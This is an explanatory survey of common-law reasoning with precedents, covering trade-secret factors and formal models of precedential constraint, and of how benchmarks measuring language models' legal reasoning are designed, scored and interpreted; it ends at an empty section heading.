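# How well language models reason with legal precedents

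## How courts reason with precedents

A precedent is an earlier decided case that bears on how a court should decide a new one. Precedents matter most in common-law systems, which grew out of English law and include those of the United States and much of the Commonwealth. A lawyer there picks out the facts that matter in a client's case, looks for similar decided cases, works out what each one settled, checks that no later court has overturned it, and argues from the similarities and differences. Much of that work is reading and writing, so it is an obvious candidate for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large bodies of existing text. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) point to growing interest in using such models for legal work and to how little researchers yet know about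 their skill at arguing from cases. Measuring that skill requires some account of what good reasoning with precedents is, and lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

A person can usually reverse a choice they made last year, and may conclude that it was a mistake. Courts give their past decisions more weight. Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (2006), explains the difference in terms of authority. A past decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it, such as able judges and full argument, give good reason to think it correct. A common-law precedent has practical authority, meaning that it is part of the law and later courts must take it into account even when they think it wrong. French courts officially only apply the law that the legislature makes. A French judgment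 on civil wrongs must cite one of a handful of short articles of the civil code and does not mention earlier cases, although lawyers regularly cite them in argument.

### Holdings, and when they bind

Most lawsuits create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about who did what. Precedents come from cases in which the law itself was disputed. In its judgment, the court typically recounts the facts, identifies the legal question, reasons about it, rules on it and announces who won. The ruling on the legal question, called the holding (the older term is *ratio decidendi*), binds later courts. The other remarks in a judgment are *obiter dicta*, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

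Lamond gives the example of a trustee (someone who holds property for another person's benefit) who wrongly gives the property away. The beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. The recipient answers that she acted in good faith and that the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property. If the court rules for the beneficiary, its holding might be that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust and without paying for it must return it. The court also considered the recipient's good faith, but this is not part of the holding because the court decided that it did not entitle her to keep the property.

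Working out a holding takes judgement, because judges seldom state it in a single sentence, and even when they do, the exact wording is not binding. The hard part is often deciding how broadly to describe the facts. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. One can read the case as a ruling about drinks, about things people consume, about articles for human use, or about anything that can injure if its maker is careless. All of these descriptions fit the facts, but with a broader description, the holding applies to more later cases. The court's reasoning usually supports one description over the others, though it sometimes leaves the question open.

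Whether a holding binds depends on which court made it and which court is now deciding. Lower courts must follow the courts above them. A federal trial judge in the United States follows the court of appeals for that circuit, and the English Court of Appeal follows the country's highest court (the House of Lords until 2009, the Supreme Court since). Most appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions, with limited power to depart from them. No court has to follow a lower one. These duties apply even when the later court thinks the earlier decision was mistaken. Lamond thinks this is hard to justify by fairness alone, since one litigant's undeserved loss is no reason to inflict the same loss on the next. He thinks predictability is a better reason, because people can plan around the law only if they can estimate what a court will do.

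A court that faces a binding precedent must either follow it by applying its holding or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters legally. For example, a second recipient of trust property might also have paid nothing, but have relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. The first holding, read literally, covers her, but the second court may rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her disadvantage can keep it. The new ruling must retain all the facts in the earlier holding and add to them, and it must still produce the earlier result on the earlier facts. The court may not distinguish the precedent by pointing to the second recipient's good faith, because the first recipient acted in good faith too and the argument would amount to saying that the first court was wrong.

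A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares that the decision was wrong and that courts should no longer follow it. Few courts can overrule a given precedent, but any court can distinguish it. The English Court of Appeal, for example, may not overrule the highest court, but it may distinguish that court's decisions whenever it finds a difference between the cases that justifies doing so.

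### Which likenesses count

Any two cases differ in some ways and are alike in countless others, some of which may be as irrelevant as the plaintiffs' hair color. The maxim that courts should treat like cases alike is therefore empty without a way to identify relevant similarities, meaning those that give a legal reason to decide two cases the same way. Which similarities are relevant depends partly on the legal question. In one of Lamond's examples, a knife resembles a gun if the question is about weapons and a teaspoon if it is about cutlery. Theorists disagree about what else determines relevance.

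The problem is most visible where no holding reaches the new facts and a lawyer argues by analogy from a case that is similar but not legally the same. Such an analogy can be strong or weak, but it does not bind the court. Cass Sunstein, among others, thinks that principles determine which similarities matter. The lawyer finds the principle that best explains and justifies a group of decisions, then asks whether it extends to the new case. Larry Alexander has objected that if some of those decisions were mistaken, a principle made to fit them will also be mistaken, and there seems to be little reason to extend it. Defenders answer that a principle close to the correct one can still carry some weight in a legal system that already relies on it. Another objection is that principles do not explain why some analogies are closer than others. If the law lets people consent to tattooing, that is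 a strong argument for letting them consent to decorative branding. The analogy between boxing and sadomasochism is much weaker, although participants in both accept some deliberately inflicted harm.

Scott Brewer and Joseph Raz give quite different accounts, but both look to the reasons behind the particular decision, which need not add up to one principle. Lamond uses the example of provocation, which used to reduce murder to manslaughter in English law. (Parliament has since replaced it with a defence called loss of control.) The same reduction may be justified for someone who killed under threat, if the point of the provocation rule is to make allowance for human frailty. But the analogy is weaker, though not destroyed, because the provoked killer lost self-control, partly through the victim's actions, whereas the threatened killer decided to kill and the victim may have done nothing.

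*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman, 2017) is the usual reference for a view that gives more weight to trained perception. On this view, an experienced lawyer sees that two cases are alike much as a doctor sees that two rashes are, and may do so before being able to say why. This fits the way law students learn which differences courts will accept, which is largely by reading cases. Lamond also observes that nobody who knew only the stated holdings would count as a competent common lawyer. The view runs into difficulty when two experienced lawyers see different likenesses, because each then has to offer reasons, and those reasons are open to the same questions as before.

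Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny that courts use a special form of reasoning to apply precedents. On their account, a precedent lays down a rule, and a later court deduces its decision from the rule and the facts unless it has the power to overrule. This makes the law predictable and explains why holdings matter so much, but it fits badly with distinguishing. If any court can add an exception whenever it finds a suitable difference, the rule does not seem to bind tightly, and it is odd that lower courts can do this to the rules of higher ones. The usual reply is that, as noted above, the later court can only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still support the old result. Lamond prefers the view that the earlier court weighed the reasons on each side, and that later courts must treat its weighing as correct but can ask whether the new facts tip the balance. His account is one of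 the competing views, and it is the closest to the formal models that computer scientists and logicians have since built.

### Factors in trade secret law

This argument was still unsettled when researchers wanted a program to compare cases, so they fixed the list of relevant facts in advance for one area of law, American trade secret law. A trade secret is valuable business information, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process, that its owner keeps secret. The owner, as plaintiff, typically sues a competitor or a former employee for taking it. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) sets out the two main questions in such a suit. The first is whether the information was a trade secret, which depends on its value and on the efforts to keep it secret. The second is whether the defendant misappropriated it, either by breaking a confidence or by using improper means.

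HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, described each case by dimensions, which are scales on which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff revealed the secret. Vincent Aleven and Ashley built its successor, CATO, in the 1990s to teach students to argue from cases. CATO replaced the scales with factors, which are recurring types of fact that tend to favour one side and are either present or absent. This made cases easier to compare but lost some information, because telling two outsiders and telling two hundred both count as the same factor. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 of CATO's factors, which are numbered F1 to F27 with no F9. The table below puts them in two separate lists, and factors on the same row are not opposites.

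| Favouring the plaintiff | Favouring the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2: defendant paid plaintiff's employee to switch sides | F1: plaintiff revealed the information in negotiations with defendant |
| F4: defendant agreed not to disclose | F3: defendant's employee was the product's sole developer |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | F5: the nondisclosure agreement did not say what was confidential |
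| F7: former employee brought development materials along | F10: plaintiff revealed the information to outsiders |
| F8: the information saved defendant time or money | F11: the information was about customers and suppliers |
| F12: outsiders received the information under restrictions | F16: reverse engineering could reveal the information |
| F13: the parties had a non-competition agreement | F17: defendant developed its product independently |
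| F14: defendant used restricted materials | F19: plaintiff took no security measures |
| F15: only plaintiff made the product | F20: competitors knew the information |
| F18: the two products were identical | F23: plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | F24: the information was available from public sources |
| F22: defendant used invasive techniques | F25: defendant did reverse-engineer the product |
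| F26: defendant used deception | F27: plaintiff revealed the information in a public forum |

Small differences in the wording of a factor matter legally. F16 applies if someone could have discovered the information by taking the product apart, while F25 applies only if the defendant actually did so. The absence of a factor does not normally help the other side. For example, a court has no reason to find for a defendant just because it did not bribe anyone. Bench-Capon identifies security measures as the only exception, which is why CATO has both F6, for taking measures, and F19, for taking none. A case can still have neither factor if the plaintiff did too much for a court to say that it took no measures but too little for the measures to count in its favour.

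CATO also arranged its factors in a factor hierarchy, a diagram that links them to the broader legal concerns and issues they support or weaken. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the 26 factors link to 11 concerns, which link to 5 issues. F19 counts against the claim that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, which bears on whether the information was a trade secret. F21 supports the claim that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which bears on whether the plaintiff and defendant had a confidential relationship. Some links are strong and others weak, so a factor can be firm evidence for one concern and only circumstantial evidence for another.

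The hierarchy lets a lawyer argue that two different facts matter for the same legal reason. Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent in which the defendant used deception (F26), and the defendant in the new case used a bribe instead. A comparison of factors alone would distinguish the cases, because F26 is missing from the new one. In Bench-Capon's treatment of such a pair, the plaintiff can answer that bribery substitutes for deception, because both are improper means of getting information. Zhang and colleagues build on this idea to define significant distinctions, which are roughly those that the other side cannot explain away.

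### When a precedent forces the outcome

Writing cases as sets of factors makes it possible to define exactly when a precedent forces a court's decision. The best-known definitions come from the philosopher John Horty. The simplest captures *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a defendant who won before must win again if the new case is at least as strong for the defendant. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states this condition as a requirement that every difference between the two cases leave the new one at least as strong for the side that won before.

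In terms of sets there are two things to check. Call the side that won the precedent W and the side that lost it L. The precedent forces a win for W in the new case if

- W's factors in the precedent ⊆ W's factors in the new case, and
- L's factors in the new case ⊆ L's factors in the precedent.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The new case must therefore have every factor that favoured the winner (W) in the precedent, and no new factors that favour the loser (L). It may have extra factors for W or lack some that favoured L.

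Zhang and colleagues give two cases to try this on. In the precedent, Company B sued a former employee and lost because it had no security measures (F19), the only factor in the case. In the new case, Company A also sues a former employee. It too had no security measures (F19), and it had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement (F23), but the employee knew that the information was confidential (F21).

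The defendant won the precedent, and the defendant's only factor there, F19, is present again, so the first condition holds. F23 also favors the defendant, which makes that side stronger than it was in the precedent. The second condition fails because the plaintiff now has F21 and had no factors in the precedent. The earlier court never had to decide whether a lack of security measures outweighs a defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential, so its decision does not force the outcome of the new case.

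If the new case lacked F21, the defendant would have to win. The defendant would also have to win if the precedent had included F21 and come out the same way, because the earlier court would then have considered the employee's knowledge and found it insufficient. But only the new case has F21, so the court may decide either way. The defendant can still argue that an employer who takes no precautions and waives confidentiality has little to complain about, whatever the employee knew.

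The condition just described is Horty's result model, which uses every factor that favoured the winner. His reason model uses only the factors on which the court actually relied, and can therefore constrain more cases. Bench-Capon illustrates the difference with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 Alabama decision about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason had taken security measures (F6) and his product was unique (F15), but the defendants argued that others could easily duplicate the recipe (F16). The court held that easy duplication did not by itself prevent the recipe from being a trade secret, and it did not mention uniqueness when it said so. Suppose a new plaintiff has security measures and an easily duplicated product that is not unique. Under the result model, *Mason* does not force a finding that the information is a trade secret, because F15 is missing.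 Under the reason model, applied to that issue alone, it does, because the court did not rely on F15. However, the result model can be applied knowing only the factors and who won, while the reason model requires someone to read the opinion and decide what the court's reason was, which brings back the old difficulty of stating a holding.

The two models agree on the F19 precedent because the defendant had only one factor to rely on. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) presents the reason model as a requirement that a court's decision be consistent with how earlier courts weighed reasons. It adds that precedents can still be seen as rules, provided that the rules allow exceptions. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty describes courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons. On this account, whichever way the new court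 decides, it will add to the ranking a comparison of F21 with F19 and F23 together.

Real collections of cases may contain conflicting precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which a plaintiff wins one case and a later plaintiff, with more factors in its favour and fewer against, loses. A third case can then be at least as strong as the first for the plaintiff and at least as strong as the second for the defendant, so the two precedents require opposite results. The factors cannot resolve this conflict, so a lawyer would want to know which court was higher and whether one decision had overruled the other.

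Scholars also disagree about whether the hierarchy should affect what a precedent forces. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty show that adding intermediate concerns can turn a forced case into an open one, or the reverse. Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, would keep them out of the test and use them only to explain decisions. In the F19 pair, the open case may look forced if each issue is considered separately. In the part of the hierarchy that Zhang and colleagues draw for this pair, F19 and F23 bear on whether the information was a trade secret, while F21 bears only on whether there was a confidential relationship. A defendant could therefore argue that the precedent already decides the trade-secret issue, since the plaintiff has nothing new to offer on it, and that without a trade secret the employee's knowledge is irrelevant.

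Judges don't have to treat cases as sets of factors, and Bench-Capon concedes that courts in a given jurisdiction may not follow the formal notion of constraint in practice. Before any formal work can begin, someone must read each judgment and decide which factors are in it. Bench-Capon did this himself for more than a dozen reported trade secret cases, and he warns readers not to rely on the results in court.

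## How to build a test and read its score

Researchers who test language models can do that reading in advance, as Bench-Capon did, or leave it to the model. The choice affects how to interpret a wrong answer. They also have to decide what counts as the right answer, which is difficult because legal experts often disagree.

### What the model reads

A full judicial opinion is the most realistic test material. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) gave models US Supreme Court opinions with a median length of 17,607 words and asked which earlier decisions each one overruled. A model that fails may have lost track of a long text, misread nineteenth-century prose or misunderstood what overruling is, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, includes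 a task in which the model classifies a single sentence as overruling an earlier case or not. This removes the difficulty of length, but it does not test whether the model can find the relevant sentence in an opinion.

Real cases usually contain several factors at once, so researchers who want to study one factor often use invented facts. Zhang and Ashley had one language model write passages of two to four sentences, a second label them against the 26 CATO factors, and a third settle disagreements. One passage for F19, the absence of security measures, describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. A human reviewer agreed with the models' labels on 217 of 220 passages. But a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of adjacent words could tell almost perfectly which passages contained a given factor. A language model could therefore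 do well on them by picking up typical phrases, without identifying the legal fact.

Language models that write test cases may change the facts by accident. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), a test about which belongings a bankrupt person may keep, reduces this risk by assembling each story from templates. A language model proposed the phrasings, and a legal professional screened them.

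A test can present each case as a list of factors, so the model doesn't have to read an opinion. In their study of distinctions, Zhang and colleagues list four factors each for the new case and the precedent, mark which side each factor favours and supply the definitions to apply. For the harder tasks, they add the factor hierarchy. An error then points to trouble in applying the definitions or following the hierarchy. But a perfect score would not show that the model could have found those factors in an opinion. Because a generator samples the factors, some combinations may also be ones that no court has faced.

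### Where the right answer comes from

An answer key is the set of answers a test counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues produce theirs with a solver, a program that applies formal rules to the factors and computes the answer. Servantez and colleagues do the same with bankruptcy statutes. A solver is consistent and can answer as many new questions as the researchers want. Its key shows whether a model followed the program's rules, but lawyers may not accept those rules. For example, scholars disagree about the role of the factor hierarchy, so researchers building a solver have to choose one view, and the test then marks answers based on other views wrong.

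A solver also needs questions with definite answers, so Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that depend on subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary". But lawyers often turn to precedents because a standard like this is vague. Solver-based tests therefore work best in the areas of law that leave the least room for argument.

Another option is to base the answer key on what a court did. The overruling study takes its 236 case pairs from the Constitution Annotated, a reference work that lists a decision as overruled only if a majority of the Supreme Court explicitly said so. This is about as firm as a legal answer key can be, but it excludes decisions that the Court limited or discredited without overruling them, and a lawyer may find the status of those decisions much harder to judge.

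Citations make a weaker answer key. COLIEE, a recurring competition in legal information retrieval, uses Canadian judgments and treats the cases each judgment cites as the relevant ones. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) applies a similar rule to 1,000 American opinions. One question comes from a New Jersey lawyer whose client was a passenger in a car that police searched without a warrant. The key contains more than a dozen citations, all from the opinion the question is based on, but another lawyer could support the same argument with other cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their reviewers sorted a sample of unmatched citations into those that were invented, garbled, real but irrelevant, and real and possibly relevant. The main score still counts all of these as wrong. A citation is also poor evidence that two cases are similar, since a court may cite a case for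 a routine point of procedure or to distinguish it.

Chinese judgments lack such citations, so researchers there ask experts which cases are relevant. Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LeCaRDv2*, built a collection of 800 criminal cases to search with and 55,192 candidates to search among. Their legal experts reached a kappa of 0.519 on overall relevance. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

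κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two experts each called half of the pairs relevant, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on about 76%. A model could match one expert exactly and still contradict the other on roughly a quarter of the pairs. LeCaRDv2 averages three ratings, which makes the answer key more stable but hides disagreements. A pair that one expert considers highly relevant and another considers irrelevant can be scored as moderately relevant.

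Which cases count as relevant also depends on the experts' instructions. The first LeCaRD collection defined relevance by the facts alone, while Li and colleagues added the penalty and the procedure, so the same two cases may count as relevant in one collection and not in the other. Experts also judge only the candidates they are given. For the first collection, three programs that mostly matched words chose 100 candidates for each query, and they could easily have missed a similar case that was worded differently. Li and colleagues added searches based on meaning and on shared statute articles to reduce this problem.

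Experts can agree even less about the quality of legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated model-written analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement on comprehensiveness had an alpha of 0.09, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By contrast, in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, two of the paper's authors reached a kappa of 0.88 when they marked answers against an official solution. With that solution and the relevant legal documents, they could mark reliably even without specialised legal expertise, but there is rarely an official solution for how similar two cases are.

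A controlled change avoids some of this difficulty. The evaluator alters one feature of a case and works out whether and how the answer should change. Under the result model described earlier, for instance, a plaintiff who must win because of a precedent must still win after gaining another favourable factor. The evaluator doesn't need to decide how strong the case was originally. The authority swap, which a later section covers, applies the same idea to the legal authority in the prompt. A controlled change can show whether an answer depends on the altered feature, but not that the original answer was right. The result is misleading if the edit also changes something else that matters legally.

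### Turning answers into a score

In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Supreme Court overruled two earlier decisions, *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*. One model in the overruling study named only *Gathers*. Under exact match, which gives credit only when the whole set is right, that answer scores zero. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, here one out of one. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found, here one out of two. A common way to combine them is F1:

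F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Exact match makes sense when an omission could hurt a client, as it might if a lawyer relied on *Booth*. But it lowers scores sharply on large sets. If a model judges each item correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a set of four entirely right 66% of the time and a set of eight only 43% of the time. So if a model scores much lower on a task with many judgements than on a task with one, the difference may come partly from the scoring.

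A score also needs a baseline, which is what a program would get by giving the same answer every time. In one task in the overruling study, the model must say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, and the right answer is always "true". Another task reverses the two cases, so the right answer is always "false". A program that always printed "false" would score zero on the first task and 100% on the second, so neither score means much without the other. The marking scheme can also affect the baseline. When a model has to identify a case in LegalCiteBench, a wrong case still earns two points out of five, so a model that named the wrong case every time would score about 40 out of 100.

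Plain accuracy counts an abstention as an error. On the "true" task, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only 42%, but Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times and was wrong only 5 times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and was wrong 55 times. Excluding the "unknown" answers, Gemini was right 95% of the time and GPT-5 76%. A lawyer who intends to check every doubtful case might prefer Gemini's pattern, but would have to check more than half of the cases.

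### How much the number of cases matters

A test uses a limited number of cases, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin for this sampling error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. At 50% accuracy with 30 cases, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points. A model that scores 50% might then have a true accuracy anywhere between about 32% and 68%.

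| Number of cases | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 17 | ±24 points |
| 30 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 236 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. This is expensive if experts have to label each one, which helps explain why expert-labeled studies are often small.

In the overruling study, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified all the overruled decisions in 173 of 236 cases and GPT-5 did so in 168. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a difference of five cases, or about 2 points, is no reason to rank one model above the other. Since both models read the same opinions, counting the cases that only one of them got right would give a sharper comparison. The margins are much wider within subgroups. Only 17 of the cases date from 1810 to 1881, and Gemini got 11 of them right while GPT-5 got 6. Each of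 those scores has a margin of about 23 points, so even a gap that large is weak evidence of a real difference.

The formula fails when a model gets everything right. Both models scored 100% on the reversed task, and Zhang and colleagues report a margin of zero. A common rule of thumb instead puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3 divided by the number of cases, which is 1.3% for 236 cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. LegalCiteBench's 23,646 questions come from 1,000 opinions, so one unusual opinion can affect about two dozen questions, and the real margin is wider than the formula gives. None of these margins accounts for mistakes in the answer key.

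### Cases that the model already knows

Supreme Court opinions and a great deal of commentary on them are freely available online, and models have probably been trained on many of these texts. A model may therefore be able to say that *Hohn v. United States* overruled *House v. Mayo* without using the opinion in its prompt. A test of reading then partly measures memory, and the model may do worse on an obscure case that requires the same skill.

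One check is to ask the question without supplying the opinion. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study of false legal statements by language models, asked models to recall facts such as the year in which a court overruled a named case. If a model can answer a question like this without the opinion, a correct answer with the opinion is weak evidence that the model read it.

Researchers can also disguise the case, though the disguise may need to be thorough. For one LegalCiteBench task, Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite opinions as a lawyer's account of a client's problem, leaving out names, courts, citations and years but keeping the legally distinctive facts. The tested models then had to name the original case without a search tool. Most scored around 40, which, as noted above, is consistent with naming a wrong case every time. But GPT-5-mini scored 74, which is possible under the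 marking scheme only if at least 57% of its answers earned more than a wrong case does. Some of that credit may have gone to related cases, but the score suggests that a model can sometimes recognise a case from its facts. Changing incidental facts as well would make recognition harder, as would using opinions issued after the model's training data ends. Servantez and colleagues published a fixed set of 9,765 questions, but they also released the software behind it, so evaluators can generate new cases instead of disguising existing ones.

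Even an entirely new case leaves open whether the model responded to the legal facts or to familiar wording. Paired cases can separate the two. Suppose a test asks whether a story contains F25, actual reverse engineering, and not just F16, the possibility of it. It might use three versions of the same story:

- The defendant bought one of the plaintiff's valves and took it apart to learn its design.
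- The defendant bought one of the plaintiff's valves and could have taken it apart to learn its design.
- An engineer at the rival firm dismantled a valve from the plaintiff's range and worked out from the pieces how it functioned.

The first and third versions both contain factor F25, but in different words. The second shares most of its words with the first but lacks F25. A model that identifies the factor should answer yes, no and yes. One that relies on familiar phrases will tend to give the first two the same answer, and one that changes its answer whenever the text changes will get the third wrong. If a model gets credit only when all three answers are correct, always giving the same answer scores zero and flipping a coin succeeds one time in eight.

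Zhang and Ashley's passages already do half of this by varying the industry, the type of information and the style while keeping the factor fixed. But their passages without a given factor are about other factors or none, rather than near-copies with one legal fact changed, which may be why a word-based program can sort them so easily. Writing near-copies takes legal care. A reader of the second version above might wonder how the defendant did learn the design, and a careless answer could introduce a different factor.

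### Language models as graders

Written legal analysis has no simple answer key, and experts are slow to mark it, so many researchers use a language model to grade it. How well this works depends a great deal on what the model is grading.

A language model grades simple matching well. In the overruling study, GPT-4o only had to decide whether the model's answer and the key referred to the same case, and it was 98% consistent with human experts on a random tenth of the responses. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* had an official answer to compare against and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. In most of its errors, it marked correct answers wrong for being underspecified. The human raters would have passed 72% of the answers and the grader passed 62%, so the tested model scored about ten points lower than it should have.

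The evidence is more mixed when the grader has to assess reasoning. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test in which models write appeal judgments, compared a model grader with four legal experts on 50 cases. The correlations ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. Kappa was 0.45 on whether the model had correctly predicted a reversal. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but most researchers would call it moderate. Agreement with experts also depends on which model does the grading. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) compared three models with three experts in rating lists of facts relevant to sentencing in 200 Chinese cases. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest to the experts' ratings, ahead of GPT-4o.

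*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. Models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o marked their answers with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. Its marks for style were close to those of the human examiners. But it rated the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument very highly, and it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners noted. Including a correct solution in the prompt evidently does not guarantee sound marking, at least for longer answers.

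Agreement among several model graders is weak evidence that their scores are accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three model graders agreed with one another far more than the human raters did on comprehensiveness (0.41 against 0.09), but each correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The graders may share biases that are largely unrelated to legal quality. However, even an excellent grader could not correlate strongly with the average of people who barely agree, so the result also casts doubt on the human scores.

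*BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, compares grading of human and model writing. The model grader's average mark was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, but averages hide errors in opposite directions, and the reviewers' own highest and lowest marks for a piece of work were typically 23.9 points apart. A stricter test measured whether the grader could replace a human when judged against one expert's marks. GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions but failed on model-written ones. Evaluators mostly need grades for model-written answers, so a grader that works well on student essays may still be unsuitable.

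### Results from older models

The overruling study and the study of distinctions both tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 from May and June 2025. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The scores remain valid for the versions tested, but a low score from 2025 is weak evidence about what a current model can do.

Scores can differ greatly even between versions of one model from the same month. In the study of distinctions, a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning before answering got 79% on a task about single distinctions, while the version that answers directly got 30%. Anyone who tested only the second version might have concluded that the task was far beyond such models. Zhang and Ashley's 2026 study looks for traces of factors inside three small open models and does not repeat the earlier tasks, so it does not update these figures.

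A test's flaws remain after its scores are out of date. If a word-based program can sort a set of passages, using a stronger language model will not make those passages a better test of legal understanding. A public test can also become less informative over time, because its questions and answers may end up in later models' training data. Someone who reruns the overruling test on a new model would want to ask the questions without the opinions first. New cases are easier to generate for the solver-based tests, and comparing the new model's scores on old and new cases would show whether familiarity had raised its score.

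## Recognising the legally relevant facts of a case

Researchers test whether a language model can recognise legally relevant facts by giving it a narrative and a list of factors defined by experts, then asking which factors are present. The experts have already decided which factors matter in trade secret law, so the model only has to judge whether the narrative contains them.

This can still take careful reading, for example to tell F16 (the information could be reverse-engineered) from F25 (the defendant did reverse-engineer it).

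Suppose an adhesives maker sues a rival over a formula. A chemist testifies that anyone with a sample could have worked out the formula in a week, which is evidence for F16 (the information could be reverse-engineered) but not for F25 (the defendant did reverse-engineer it). If the rival then proves that its own staff learned the formula by analysing a sample, both factors apply. But if the rival's laboratory notes begin only after its product went on sale, the court may reject its account, leaving only F16. A reader who went by vocabulary would probably find F25 in all three versions, because each mentions samples, chemists and formulas, and the last includes the rival's claim to have reverse-engineered the adhesive.

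### Labelling sentences in court opinions

Much of the recent work on real opinions concerns traffic stops. In the United States, a police officer needs "reasonable suspicion" of drug trafficking to detain a driver and look for drugs. Courts decide whether the officer had it from facts such as nervous behaviour, unusual travel plans and a smell seemingly meant to mask drugs. Morgan Gray, Jaromir Savelka, Wesley Oliver and Kevin Ashley suggested in *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors* (2022) that these facts are harder to identify automatically than those in disputes over internet domain names. Seven law students spent two months labelling 211 opinions for the study, at a cost of several thousand dollars.

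In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and the same two colleagues then asked OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to label each sentence of an opinion as one of 18 factors, as the court's conclusion, or as neither. The prompt was almost a copy of the instructions for human annotators. It described the legal problem, defined each factor and gave a few labelled examples, followed by 40 sentences to label. In one of these sentences, a passenger did almost all the talking, which can be a sign of nervousness, and GPT-4 labelled the sentence as nervous behaviour.

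OpenAI replaced both models long ago, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The table compares the labels given by the models and two law students with a legal expert's.

| Annotator | Same label as the expert | Kappa | Overlap per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Students working alone | 91% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Students correcting GPT-4's labels | 90% | 0.57 | 0.79 |

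The last column shows the number of factors that both annotators found in a case, divided by the number that at least one of them found. For example, if the expert finds nervousness, refusal of consent and unusual travel plans, and the model finds nervousness, refusal of consent and a furtive movement, they share two of four factors, so the overlap is 0.5.

GPT-4's 80% agreement with the expert is less impressive than it looks, because roughly 90% of the sentences contain no factor. A program that never found one would agree with the expert about 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Gray and colleagues worry that kappa is too harsh when one label is so common, and also report Gwet's AC1, on which GPT-4 scored 0.77. But the program that never finds a factor would score about 0.9 on AC1, so kappa and the overlap per case are more informative here.

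GPT-4 assigned a factor, right or wrong, to 89% of the sentences in which the expert had found one. The researchers conclude that it was better at spotting relevant sentences than at naming the factor. However, this measure ignores false alarms, so a model that labelled every sentence would score 100%. GPT-4 must have raised many false alarms. It disagreed with the expert on 20% of sentences, and if only about a tenth of the sentences contain a factor, mistakes on those could explain at most about half of the disagreement.

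False alarms do less harm if a person checks GPT-4's labels, as the researchers proposed. The students' final labels matched GPT-4's 86% of the time, so they did not simply accept its suggestions. They said the work went faster with its help, but nobody timed it. Their agreement with the expert on individual sentences was about the same with and without help. The overlap per case was higher with help, but the two figures come from different sets of at most 30 opinions each, so the gain may be due to chance.

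### Discovering factors without a list

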